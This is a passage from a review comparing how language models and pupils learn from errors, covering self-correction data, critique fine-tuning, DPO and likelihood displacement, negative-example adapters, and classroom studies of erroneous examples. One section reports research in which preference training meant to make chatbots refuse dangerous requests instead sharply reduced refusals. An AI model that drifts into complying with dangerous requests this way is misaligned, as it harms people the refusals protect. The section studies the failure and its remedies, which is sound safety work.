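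A model can also learn the wording of a correction without getting better at correcting. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed models off topic by altering their internal activity as the models wrote. After fine-tuning on artificial examples of self-correction, an eight-billion-parameter model interrupted itself and started again more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to be improvements than before. The researchers tried only one way of fine-tuning, so others may work better.

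### Mistakes corrected by a stronger model

An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, used records with both a correction and an explanation. They collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems from several models, and GPT-4 corrected them. For the decimals question, the prompt would contain the question and Maya's solution. The response would then be something like this:

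> Incorrect step: step 1. Explanation: it compares 25 with 7 as whole numbers, but the 7 stands for tenths and the 25 for hundredths. Correct solution: 0.7 is 70 hundredths and 0.25 is 25 hundredths, so 0.7 is larger.

Maya's solution is in the prompt and the training target is the correction, so the model doesn't practise writing her mistake. The researchers kept only corrections that reached the right final answer. When they checked 50 by hand, four either failed to identify the wrong step or explained it badly.

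They fine-tuned five models on a mixture of these records and ordinary correct solutions. In all 25 combinations of model and test, models trained on the mixture scored higher than those trained on the correct solutions alone, by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems, the mixture raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 81.4% to 83.5%.

The mixture might have done better only because it contained more text. To test this, An and colleagues added just the corrected solution from each correction to the ordinary training data. This set had as many records as the mixture and lacked only the mistakes and explanations. All but the smallest of the five models still did better with the full corrections.

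They also added more correct solutions until both sets had the same number of tokens. The large model scored 83.5% with corrections and 82.1% without, and a smaller one scored 65.7% and 64.2%. Each difference is about 20 questions and could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tested each model at 20 points during training and reported its best score, which makes small differences even less reliable. The results favour corrections fairly consistently, but the advantage over the same amount of correct text is small.

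Even if the advantage is real, it might come from the explanation rather than the mistake. GPT-4's explanations contain reasoning, about place value for example, that ordinary solutions tend to leave out. Adding more correct solutions to the same problems no longer helped the large model much, so almost any new kind of useful text might have helped more. A fairer comparison would give the other model equally detailed explanations of why the right solution works that don't mention a mistake.

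These models improved with low-rank fine-tuning, which seems to contradict Ye and colleagues. But the gains were small, as was the improvement in Ye's best low-rank version. An and colleagues' models had also been pretrained on varied text, probably including some corrections, whereas Ye's had seen only error-free solutions. As An and colleagues added more corrections for MATH, a set of competition problems, training all the parameters became much more effective than low-rank fine-tuning, which fits Ye's finding.

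### Errors or harder problems?

*LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined explanations with the retry format. Each record contains the start of a solution, a mistake, an explanation of what went wrong, and then either a corrected step or a new start with a different approach. An eight-billion-parameter model made some of the mistakes, and GPT-4o wrote the others to imitate the kinds of error that the smaller model tends to make.

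The smaller model then averaged 62.4% on seven mathematics tests after training on about 89,000 of these records, compared with 58.3% after training on a similar number of GPT-4o's ordinary solutions. Another comparison came closer to separating the effect of errors from that of extra text by giving each correct solution an alternative solution and a similar problem, but no mistake. The model trained on this material averaged 60.1%, so some of the original advantage may have come from additional correct reasoning. But when Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different model, the additional material without errors did slightly worse than ordinary solutions, and the records with errors still produced the best results.

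The choice of training problems made a bigger difference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three training sets of about 90,000 records each.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | 79.2 | 38.3 | 58.7 |
| Correct solutions, weighted towards hard problems | 81.7 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Corrected errors, weighted towards hard problems | 83.1 | 44.8 | 63.9 |

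Models did better with correct solutions to harder problems than with corrected errors on the original selection of problems. Concentrating on hard problems added 5.2 points. When both sets were weighted towards hard problems, corrected errors had an advantage of 1.8 points, but this figure is uncertain because a different model wrote the correct solutions. A developer with a limited budget might do better to look for harder problems first.

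Pan and colleagues also found that letting an error continue lowers accuracy. In their records, the wrong solution stops at the first wrong step and the correction follows. When they included the whole wrong solution before the correction, accuracy on MATH fell from 38.3% to 22.8%. A long wrong solution gives the model much more practice at continuing after a mistake, the opposite of what the correction is supposed to teach.

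The variety of errors mattered too. Using only the smaller model's own mistakes, with the same number of records, reduced accuracy on MATH to 32.1%. GPT-4o's deliberate errors probably covered more kinds of mistake, so this result doesn't mean that models learn less from their own errors as such.

### Training on critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to assess answers instead of writing them. In one training example, the prompt asks how cell division by mitosis keeps organisms alive and includes a student's answer. The answer is mostly right, but it states that mitosis helps to produce eggs and sperm. GPT-4o wrote the response, which approves of the rest, explains that a different process, meiosis, produces them, and concludes that the answer is wrong.

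The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on 50,000 critiques and then had it solve problems without any critique. The table compares its average accuracy on six mathematics tests with the results of other kinds of training on questions from the same source.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 37.8% |
| Original answers, unchecked | 35.1% |
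| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o's critiques, shorter ones only | 55.2% |

The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers is the most important, because the same model wrote both kinds of text. Critiques tend to be longer than ordinary answers, but the shorter ones, which are about the same length, still had an advantage of 4.8 points. Quality can't explain the advantage in any simple way either, because Wang and colleagues found inaccuracies in roughly a fifth of the 50 critiques they checked.

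Some of the benefit of training on critiques may come from avoiding the harm that training on checked answers can do. On GSM8K, the model scored 91.6% before any fine-tuning, 78.8% after training on checked answers and 90.9% after training on critiques. Training on critiques avoided most of that drop, but didn't improve on the model's original score.

It isn't clear that the errors mattered. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers in the critique data to be correct, so most critiques explained why an answer was right. Wang and colleagues did get somewhat better results from this dataset than from critiques of answers in two cleaner ones, as we would expect if errors helped. But it also covered a wider range of subjects, which could also explain the difference. They could test whether errors help by training one model only on critiques of correct answers and another on the same number of critiques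 of wrong ones.

Writing critiques may have given the model practice at working out why each step in a solution follows, which would help whether the answer under review was right or wrong. The benefit doesn't seem to have come from the model catching its own errors. When Wang and colleagues asked it to criticise and revise its solutions during the tests, it did slightly worse than when it answered directly. It overlooked real mistakes and found fault with correct solutions.

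### Wrong answers in the prompt

In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need explanations at all. Without any training, they put eight example problems in the prompt and gave seven models four kinds of task, such as solving a new problem or fixing a wrong solution. One version of the prompt had only correct solutions, another added a wrong solution to each example, and a third also included GPT-4's explanation of what was wrong.

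The models usually did best when the prompt showed wrong and right solutions without explanations. This prompt beat the one with explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, task and set of problems. On new problems, its average advantage was 1.9 percentage points over the prompt with explanations and 1.6 over the one with only correct solutions.

Longer prompts alone can improve performance, so the researchers also tried 14 correct examples, which took up about as much space as the eight pairs. The pairs still did better in more than 80% of cases, which suggests that the wrong solutions were useful. Some of the training experiments lack this comparison with extra correct text.

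The models could apparently work out what was wrong without help. They judged whether solutions were correct and explained why, and human experts rated the explanations from 0 to 2. The average was 1.01 for models that had seen example explanations, 0.98 for those that had seen only wrong and right solutions, and 0.68 for those that had seen only right ones. Große and Renkl's stronger learners likewise didn't need the errors highlighted.

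The explanations may also have been a distraction, because a model that has just read eight of them may start writing another instead of solving the problem. The researchers put the instructions after the examples and allowed long answers to reduce this effect, but may not have eliminated it. They also used the first suitable wrong answers they found instead of testing many different sets, so we don't know how much the result depends on the choice of examples.

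These findings don't show that explanations are useless in training. While a model writes, it has access to the examples in its prompt but not to those it trained on. In a prompt, the model only reads explanations, whereas a model trained on An and colleagues' records also learns to write them, including the correct reasoning they contain.

Alazraki and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with fine-tuning. The training data would be fairly easy to get, since weak models produce plenty of wrong answers and stronger ones can supply the right ones. The most useful version would borrow the design that Kopp and colleagues used with medical students. One copy of a model would train on correct solutions alone, a second on correct solutions with explanations of why they work, a third on wrong and correct solutions, and a fourth on wrong and correct solutions with explanations of the mistakes.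 All four would train on the same number of tokens. If the second copy did as well as the fourth, it would be worth adding explanations to the training data but not errors.

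## Does it help to set the error beside the right answer?

Pupils in one small experiment learned more about decimals from comparing wrong examples with right ones than from comparing right ones with each other. In a larger experiment, adding wrong examples brought no overall benefit. Language models can improve when they train on pairs of right and wrong answers, and plausible wrong answers seem to be the most useful. But a widely used loss for such pairs depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so the loss can fall even while the right answer becomes less likely.

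### Comparing two examples on one page

Someone who studies one example at a time may fix on superficial features, such as the particular numbers in a problem. Seeing a second example beside it can show them which features matter. Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2020), in *How can cognitive science research help improve education?*, describe worksheets on which two fictional pupils solve 5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8. Mandy multiplies out the brackets and needs five steps, while Erica needs only three because she starts by subtracting 3(y + 1) from both sides. Pupils using the worksheets then explain why the answers agree and why they might choose Erica's way. In five classroom experiments, pupils who compared methods like this became more flexible in choosing a method than pupils who studied the examples one after another. They sometimes understood the concepts better too.

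Mandy and Erica are both right, so those experiments are about comparison in general. *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples* (Durkin, 2009) tested errors specifically, with 74 fourth- and fifth-graders who were learning about the size of decimals. Durkin randomly assigned them to compare either correct examples with incorrect ones or correct examples with each other. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson published what appears to be the same experiment in 2012.

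The pupils who saw errors did better on both procedural knowledge (knowing what steps to take) and conceptual knowledge (which here includes understanding what makes one decimal larger than another). Since both groups compared examples, comparison alone can't explain the difference. The pupils who saw errors also talked more often about correct concepts, such as the magnitude of a decimal. Große and Renkl found the opposite with probability problems, where learners who studied incorrect solutions gave fewer explanations based on principles. Having the right answer on the same page may have made it easier for the pupils in the decimal study to think about why it was right.

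With about 37 pupils in each group, an advantage would usually have to be almost half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Significant results from experiments this small tend to overstate the benefit.

Durkin (2012), in *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, followed up with 342 pupils in the same grades. One group compared incorrect with correct examples, a second studied incorrect and correct examples one at a time, and a third studied only correct examples, also one at a time. After about two hours of work with a partner, the groups did not differ overall in procedural knowledge, conceptual knowledge or the number of errors that came from misconceptions. But pupils who had rarely shown misconceptions beforehand learned procedures better when they studied the incorrect and correct examples one at a time than when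 they compared them. After the lessons, about 36% of all the pupils were still highly confident when they made errors.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because no group in the larger experiment compared correct examples with each other. They could both be right if comparing two correct examples is a worse way to learn about decimals than almost any other method. The simpler explanation is that the first experiment overestimated the benefit. The larger experiment had a good chance of detecting an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations, but not one as small as the average of 0.136 that Alemdag and colleagues found.

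Durkin suggests that comparison may have overwhelmed some pupils. *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) gives some support for this. It reports that beginners in algebra learned less from comparing two correct methods than from studying them separately. That disadvantage disappeared in a later experiment with less content and an extra half hour. A teacher who wants to put Maya's answer beside a correct one should therefore probably allow plenty of time. The 2020 review also recommends lining up the two examples, asking about a specific difference between them, and summarising the main point at the end.

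### What the DPO loss rewards

Preference optimisation is the closest counterpart in model training. Each training record contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A widely used version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one record, its loss is:

L(θ) = − log σ( β × [ (log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)) − (log π_θ(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

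Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to a whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. π_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training began. The first inner bracket is therefore the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since then, and the second is the change for the rejected answer.

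The margin is the difference between the two changes. The number β scales the margin, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the scaled margin into a number between 0 and 1. The loss approaches zero as the margin grows in favor of the chosen answer.

Before training, both changes are zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 5. The margin is −2 − (−5) = 3, and the loss is:

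− log σ(0.1 × 3) = − log 0.574 ≈ 0.554

The loss has improved, although the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely than before (e² ≈ 7.4). The rejected answer is about 150 times less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had risen by 3 and the rejected one had not changed. Training also continues from here, because the strength of the push on both answers, β × σ(−β × margin), has fallen only from 0.050 to 0.043.

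### How the right answer can lose out

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training even though the loss is also falling. Several earlier papers had reported it and attributed it to factors such as long answers or large training sets. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers.

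Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned models to give the chosen word, then used DPO on one prompt. The table gives averages over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Probability of the chosen word before DPO and at its lowest | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "yes" |
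| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The third row is harmless, though it looks alarming, because the probability went to the same word with different capitalization or an extra space. In the other three rows, where the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words that mean something different from the chosen word.

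A toy example shows how this can happen. A model calculates a score for every word from its internal state, then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose one number in that state represents how negative the answer should be. Raising it by 1 adds 1 to the score for "No" and 2 to the score for "Never", and subtracts 1 from the score for "Yes". If training can change only this number, it has to lower the number to favour "No" over "Never", which also lowers the score for "No" and raises the score for "Yes".

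| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after lowering the number by 2 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 84% | 1 | 27% |
| Never | 1 | 11% | −3 | 0.5% |
| Yes | 0 | 4% | 2 | 73% |

"No" was about 7 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 55 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "Yes" is now the most probable answer. Real models have thousands of such numbers, and training also changes how each word responds to them. Razin and colleagues give a general version of this argument, in which the words that gain most are those whose internal representation points in the direction from the rejected word to the chosen one.

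The researchers then tried to train two chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. For each request, they had the chatbot generate two answers and preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, another model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Similar drops occurred on requests held back from training. The training aimed only to produce refusals, so it had no competing goal such as helpfulness.

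In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. This is like a teacher crossing out a correct answer because another was better worded. Training only on pairs without refusals also reduced refusals, so the pairs of two refusals were not the whole problem.

### Preventing displacement

One remedy adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a weight λ:

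L_total = L_DPO − λ × log π_θ(y_w | x)

In the worked example, the DPO loss fell by 0.139 while the log-probability of the chosen answer fell by 2. If λ is 0.1, the extra term rises by 0.2, so the total loss goes up and training would no longer favour that change. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusals.

Choosing better pairs was even more effective. The researchers devised a score for how similar the chosen and rejected answers are in the model's internal representation, and tested it by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The more similar the two answers in each pair were, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell. With the least similar pairs, it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

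For the refusal training, they then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length. This increased refusals more than the extra term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, refusals fell again. Because this method discards at least 85% of the pairs, a developer would have to generate a lot of them.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) split each DPO update into a part that raises the probability of the chosen answer and a part that lowers the probability of the rejected one. They gave more weight to the chosen answer early in training and to the rejected answer later. Models trained this way won more comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, than models trained with ordinary DPO. The researchers present the method as a way to improve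 performance, not as a cure for displacement.

They also ran a fairly direct test of whether the rejected answers are useful. The model won fewer comparisons when they removed the part of the update that lowers the probability of the rejected answer early in training, or the part that raises the probability of the chosen answer later on. Each part seems to limit the other's effect.

Razin and colleagues point out that displacement is probably harmless in much of ordinary chatbot training, since DPO has often improved models' performance there. If a question has many good answers, a model can become less likely to give the chosen one and still answer well.

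### One adapter for right answers, another for wrong ones

DPO combines right and wrong answers in one loss, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, kept them apart. They trained two adapters, which are sets of added parameters like those in low-rank fine-tuning. One adapter learned to produce right answers to multiple-choice questions and the other learned to produce wrong ones. To answer a new question q, their system scored each option a by the difference:

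score(a) = log p₊(a | q) − log p₋(a | q)

Here p₊ is the probability from the adapter for right answers, and p₋ is the probability from the adapter for wrong ones. One question asks which substance is a compound, and the options include table salt, which is right, and salt water, which is a mixture. Suppose the first adapter gives table salt a probability of 0.30 and salt water 0.35, so on its own it would choose the wrong answer. If the second adapter gives them 0.10 and 0.40, the scores are log(0.30/0.10) ≈ 1.10 for table salt and log(0.35/0.40) ≈ −0.13 for salt water, so the system chooses table salt.

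The questions came from ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible ending for a short text. For ARC, the researchers had 6,615 training questions and tested on 1,172 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
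| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Most of the improvement on ARC came when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points. Each doubling of the number of right answers added less than one point. The right answers weren't necessary, since the results were fairly similar when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first adapter with the original model.

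The second adapter was most useful when it trained on wrong options from the same question, such as salt water, and less useful when the wrong answers came from other science questions or from HellaSwag. Hamdan and Yuret connect this with Patrick Winston's 1970 work on how a computer could learn a concept. Winston's program learned what an arch is partly from near misses, such as two upright blocks that touch each other, with a third on top. A near miss differs from an arch in only one important respect, so it shows which feature the concept requires.

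### Did the second adapter just learn to spot a distractor?

The wrong options in a multiple-choice test, called distractors, may have a recognisable style because the test writer has to invent them. The second adapter could have learned that style. Subtracting its score would then favour options that don't look like distractors, even if the model had learned nothing about which answers are true.

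This is a serious possibility for HellaSwag, because a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. A difference in style could explain much of the rise to 96.3%.

Style is a less complete explanation for ARC. When Hamdan and Yuret borrowed wrong answers from other ARC questions, the combinations were sometimes odd, such as "reduce the energy requirements" as an answer to the question about compounds. The borrowed answers had the same style as other ARC distractors but were less useful, so the connection between the question and the wrong answer must matter too. But some of that connection may also be a habit of test writers. "Salt water", for example, shares a word with the right answer, and an adapter might learn to expect this sort of resemblance.

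Endings from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano", don't resemble ARC's distractors in style or make plausible mistakes about science. An adapter trained on them still raised accuracy on ARC to about 70%, compared with 66.3% with right answers alone. One possible reason is that the model gives common phrases a fairly high probability after almost any question. An adapter trained on irrelevant answers would learn roughly how common a phrase is, and subtracting its score would correct for that. If so, about a quarter of Mistral-7B's improvement from wrong answers did not come from learning from errors.

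Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so it must already have known the right ones. On new questions, the second adapter lowered the probability of the right answers, even though it had seen no right answers during fine-tuning. That fits their explanation, but an adapter that had only learned the style of distractors would also lower the probability of answers written differently.

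Training the second adapter on ARC's wrong options without the questions would test the two explanations. If accuracy still reached about 80%, style would be the likely cause. Testing the same adapter on science questions written by a different group would also help, because one group's writing habits might not carry over.

Whatever the explanation, the 15-point gain is weak evidence of how much a chatbot would improve. The system scored each option separately, without showing the model the alternatives, so the original 60.0% probably understates Mistral-7B's knowledge. Two adapters are also awkward to use for writing text, and Hamdan and Yuret recommend them mainly for checking existing answers.

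### Wrong solutions that look right

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested near misses on models that write out solutions to mathematics problems. They suspected that ordinary failures are often too obviously wrong to be useful, so they trained a separate model to make convincing mistakes. They rewarded it most for solutions that had a wrong final answer, the right format, and reasoning that automatic judges rated highly. In one example, a convincing wrong solution scored 3.34 for quality, a correct one 3.21, and an ordinary failure −3.13.

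The researchers started with three models already trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. They then applied DPO to each model, using its own correct solutions as the chosen answers and wrong solutions from various sources as the rejected ones. They also tried fine-tuning the models to imitate wrong solutions. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests and two science tests. These averages are recalculated because the published ones divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

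| Training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.06 | 36.73 | 28.03 |
| Imitating wrong solutions | 43.27 | 36.44 | 26.77 |
| DPO with ordinary failures | 44.41 | 32.32 | 27.44 |
| DPO with errors from a model trained on a simpler reward | 44.21 | 36.55 | 25.67 |
| DPO with convincing errors | 45.59 | 37.36 | 28.31 |

Convincing errors were the only kind that improved on reinforcement learning in all three models, but the gains were small, at about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but in the published results for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.03 is the gap between DPO with convincing errors and imitation of wrong solutions.

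The gains are also uneven. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 4.8 points on ARC, but its average on the other six tests fell slightly. Llama-3.1-8B's low average with ordinary failures is due to GPQA, a difficult science test with four options per question. It scored 21.2% there, worse than guessing, which may mean that it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. On the other six tests, it averaged 28.5 with ordinary failures and 27.8 with convincing errors. Di and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that convincing errors improve a model, and somewhat better evidence that the choice of errors can make DPO harmful.

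Another of their experiments shows that rejected answers should really be wrong. They trained the original Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, and its average on the mathematics tests rose from 33.3 to 34.5 when every rejected solution had to have a wrong final answer. Without that requirement, the average fell to 27.0. Ye and colleagues' models also did much worse when the training data marked too many good steps as mistakes.

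### Can an error be too close to the right answer?

Razin and colleagues recommend pairs that are clearly different. This seems to conflict with the other two experiments, whose results support using wrong answers that are close to the right one.

Two texts can be close in different ways. A near miss may share most of its wording with the right answer but differ in the one respect that matters, and two refusals may both be right even though they are worded differently. Razin and colleagues found that similar wording did not predict displacement, so a developer could in principle look for wrong answers that resemble the right one in wording but that the model represents differently. None of these three experiments tested whether such pairs work best.

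The training methods also differ. Hamdan and Yuret's adapters had separate parameters, so training one on wrong answers couldn't change the one trained on right answers. Di and colleagues did use DPO, but judged it by test scores. A mathematics problem usually has many correct solutions, so a model can become less likely to write the chosen one without becoming less accurate.

Where the comparison takes place also limits the analogy with pupils. A pupil who sees Maya's answer beside a correct one can look at both and ask how they differ. In DPO, the model processes the two answers separately, and only the loss combines them. Hamdan and Yuret's system makes the comparison after training, when it scores the options. Alazraki and colleagues put pairs of wrong and right solutions in a prompt, which is closer to the pupil's situation because the model could use both while writing.

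### Are a model's own errors more useful?

There is a good theoretical reason to train a model on errors that it actually makes. Suppose that a model gives a certain wrong answer 10% of the time. If DPO makes that answer a thousand times less likely, almost 10 percentage points of probability become available for other answers. If the wrong answer came from another model and had a probability of one in a million to begin with, the same reduction would free almost nothing. Yet with β at 0.1 and no change in the chosen answer, the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.406 in both cases. (The next section discusses where the probability goes when training only penalises an answer.)

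*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2024) argues for using on-policy data, meaning answers that the model in training wrote itself.

The experiments described here don't show a clear advantage for a model's own errors. In Razin and colleagues' work on refusals, pairs of answers written by the chatbot itself caused displacement, while pairs from various other models did not. But most of the chatbot's own pairs consisted of two refusals, and people had labelled the pairs from other models. When the researchers kept only the chatbot's pairs whose two answers differed most, those worked well too, so the similarity of the answers probably mattered more than which model wrote them.

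Convincing errors from a separate model worked better on average than ordinary failures in all three of Di and colleagues' models. Pan and colleagues also got worse results from a model's own mistakes than from a mixture that included GPT-4o's. In both cases, the errors from other models differed in quality or variety as well as in origin. To isolate the effect of origin, a researcher would have to pair the same right solution with either the model's own error or an equally plausible one from another model. Hartmann and colleagues found that looking at another student's attempts prepared students just as well as making their own did. Their experiment is still a better test of the question in people than these studies are in models.

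A model's own errors also go out of date. Developers usually write or collect the pairs for DPO before training starts, and the model may soon stop making the errors in them. Many kinds of reinforcement learning avoid this by having the model produce new answers throughout training. Wang and colleagues, who separated the two parts of the DPO update, also separated the corresponding parts of two such methods, PPO and GRPO. Raising the probability of successful answers moved the models towards the answers they would eventually give, while lowering the probability of unsuccessful ones mostly moved them in the opposite direction. The researchers think this may keep a model from settling too early on one way of answering. If so, a model's fresh errors may be useful mainly because they keep it trying alternatives, whereas Durkin expected pupils to benefit from seeing a wrong answer next to a right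 one.

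## How much must the learner already know?

People who know little about a subject probably learn less from errors if they have to find and explain them without help. When a worksheet marks the error, weaker pupils may benefit at least as much as stronger ones, although the evidence is inconsistent. Language models can improve even when training only penalises their wrong answers, but mainly on tasks they already sometimes get right.

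### Why beginners may need correct examples

Teaching methods that work for beginners can be useless or even harmful for more experienced learners, and vice versa. Kalyuga and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes an experiment in which a long written explanation of an equation didn't help advanced students, who could understand the equation without it. Similarly, Doherty (2015), in *The Effects of Error Reflection and Perceived Functionality of Errors*, cites evidence that worked examples help most when learners have little prior knowledge.

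Erroneous examples give less guidance than correct ones, so we might expect them to suit people who already know the basics. Doherty describes Ohlsson's theory that people detect an error when it conflicts with something they believe. A pupil who thinks that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 will see no conflict in Maya's answer. Even if the teacher says that Maya is wrong, the pupil can't repair her reasoning without knowing how tenths compare with hundredths.

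On the other hand, beginners have the most errors to correct. Doherty suggests that highlighting an error would let them benefit from it without having to detect it. This fits Große and Renkl's finding that highlighting helped only the weaker learners.

### Fractions and algebra

Heemsoth and Heinze (2014) taught fractions to 195 sixth-graders, who reflected on either incorrect or correct examples. Pupils who already knew a lot about fractions learned more from the incorrect examples, and pupils who knew little learned more from the correct ones. The incorrect examples improved pupils' knowledge of what doesn't work, but that improvement didn't explain the effect on what they learned about fractions.

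The two exercises differed in more than whether they contained errors. According to Doherty, pupils given correct examples described the solution, explained why it was right and then solved a similar problem. Pupils given incorrect examples had to find the wrong step, explain it, suggest why the fictional pupil had made the mistake and then solve the problem correctly. The weaker pupils may have struggled with these extra tasks rather than with the error itself.

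Barbieri and Booth (2016) made the exercise easier. According to the What Works Clearinghouse, the incorrect examples had the key mistakes highlighted and came with prompts about what the fictional pupil should have done instead. Pupils in five algebra classrooms, mostly eighth-graders, completed four 20-minute worksheets on systems of equations. The incorrect examples gave no significant advantage overall, but later papers cite the experiment as evidence that they particularly help pupils with low prior knowledge, which is the opposite of what Heemsoth and Heinze found.

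This result is less solid than the citations suggest. Doherty, who also publishes as Barbieri, described what appears to be the same experiment while the paper was still under review. In that account, the benefit did not depend on prior knowledge, and pupils with low expectations of success gained most in conceptual understanding. These may largely be the same pupils who knew little mathematics, since such pupils often expect to do badly. But each group had fewer than 50 pupils, and researchers who examine several subgroups of a sample this small can easily find a difference by chance.

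The overall result is also unclear. The What Works Clearinghouse lists two averages for the group with incorrect examples, 48.30 and 55.27, presumably from different analyses. The pupils who only solved problems averaged 50.34, which is between the two.

Other experiments don't support a simple rule either. Doherty reports that the benefit Adams and colleagues found for erroneous decimal examples was similar for pupils with low and high prior knowledge. Those pupils had to find the errors themselves, but a computer program gave them feedback. In the early account of Booth and colleagues' algebra experiment, pupils with the weakest understanding of concepts benefited most from studying only incorrect examples, while average pupils benefited most from a mixture. But the 64 pupils were divided into three groups and then by ability, so each subgroup can have had only about seven pupils.

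*Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024) recommends a mixture of correct and incorrect examples for pupils with little prior knowledge. Pupils who studied the mixture did better than those who studied either kind alone. But pupils who instead solved problems and received corrective feedback did as well as those who studied the mixture, so a teacher who can provide that feedback may not need the examples.

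Durkin found that pupils with few misconceptions did worse when they compared incorrect examples with correct ones, having wondered whether weaker pupils would find incorrect examples overwhelming.

Booth argued in an interview with Education Week (2023) that struggling pupils may gain even more than others from seeing both correct and incorrect examples, if the worksheet clearly marks the error and asks pupils to explain it. Booth thinks that asking them to judge whether a solution is right doesn't work. The best reading of the mixed results is probably that beginners can learn from an error if somebody else points it out, because they lack the knowledge to find it themselves.

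### Less able trainees and error management training

The argument about beginners seems to imply that error management training would favour more able people, since trainees have to work out for themselves what went wrong. Keith's dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, tested this with 110 university students learning a computer program. As usual, students given error management training did worse during practice than those given step-by-step instruction, but better on new kinds of task.

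In both groups, cognitive ability predicted how well students did during training. On the new tasks, it predicted performance only in the group that had avoided errors. The less able students therefore seem to have had the most to gain from error management training. Keith's explanation is that tasks depend less on ability as people practise them, and students who have to explore get more practice at handling new problems.

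Gully and colleagues' radar experiment seems to contradict this, because encouragement to make errors worked better for more able trainees. But that experiment tested people during practice, and ability also mattered during practice in Keith's experiment.

Cognitive ability is also different from prior knowledge. A less able student may have used similar software for years. Keith's result suggests that people don't need exceptional ability to learn from their own errors, at least with software that lets them see what happened, but it doesn't show that they could do so without knowing the basics.

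### What a penalty does to the other answers

Developers can also train a language model by penalising wrong answers without supplying the right ones. The probability a wrong answer loses goes to other answers, and the model's existing probabilities largely determine which ones.

The function that converts a model's scores into probabilities is called the softmax. If z_v is the score, or logit, of answer v, its probability is:

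p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Suppose that the model gives a wrong answer w and training lowers its log-probability, which is:

log p_w = z_w − log Σᵤ exp(z_u)

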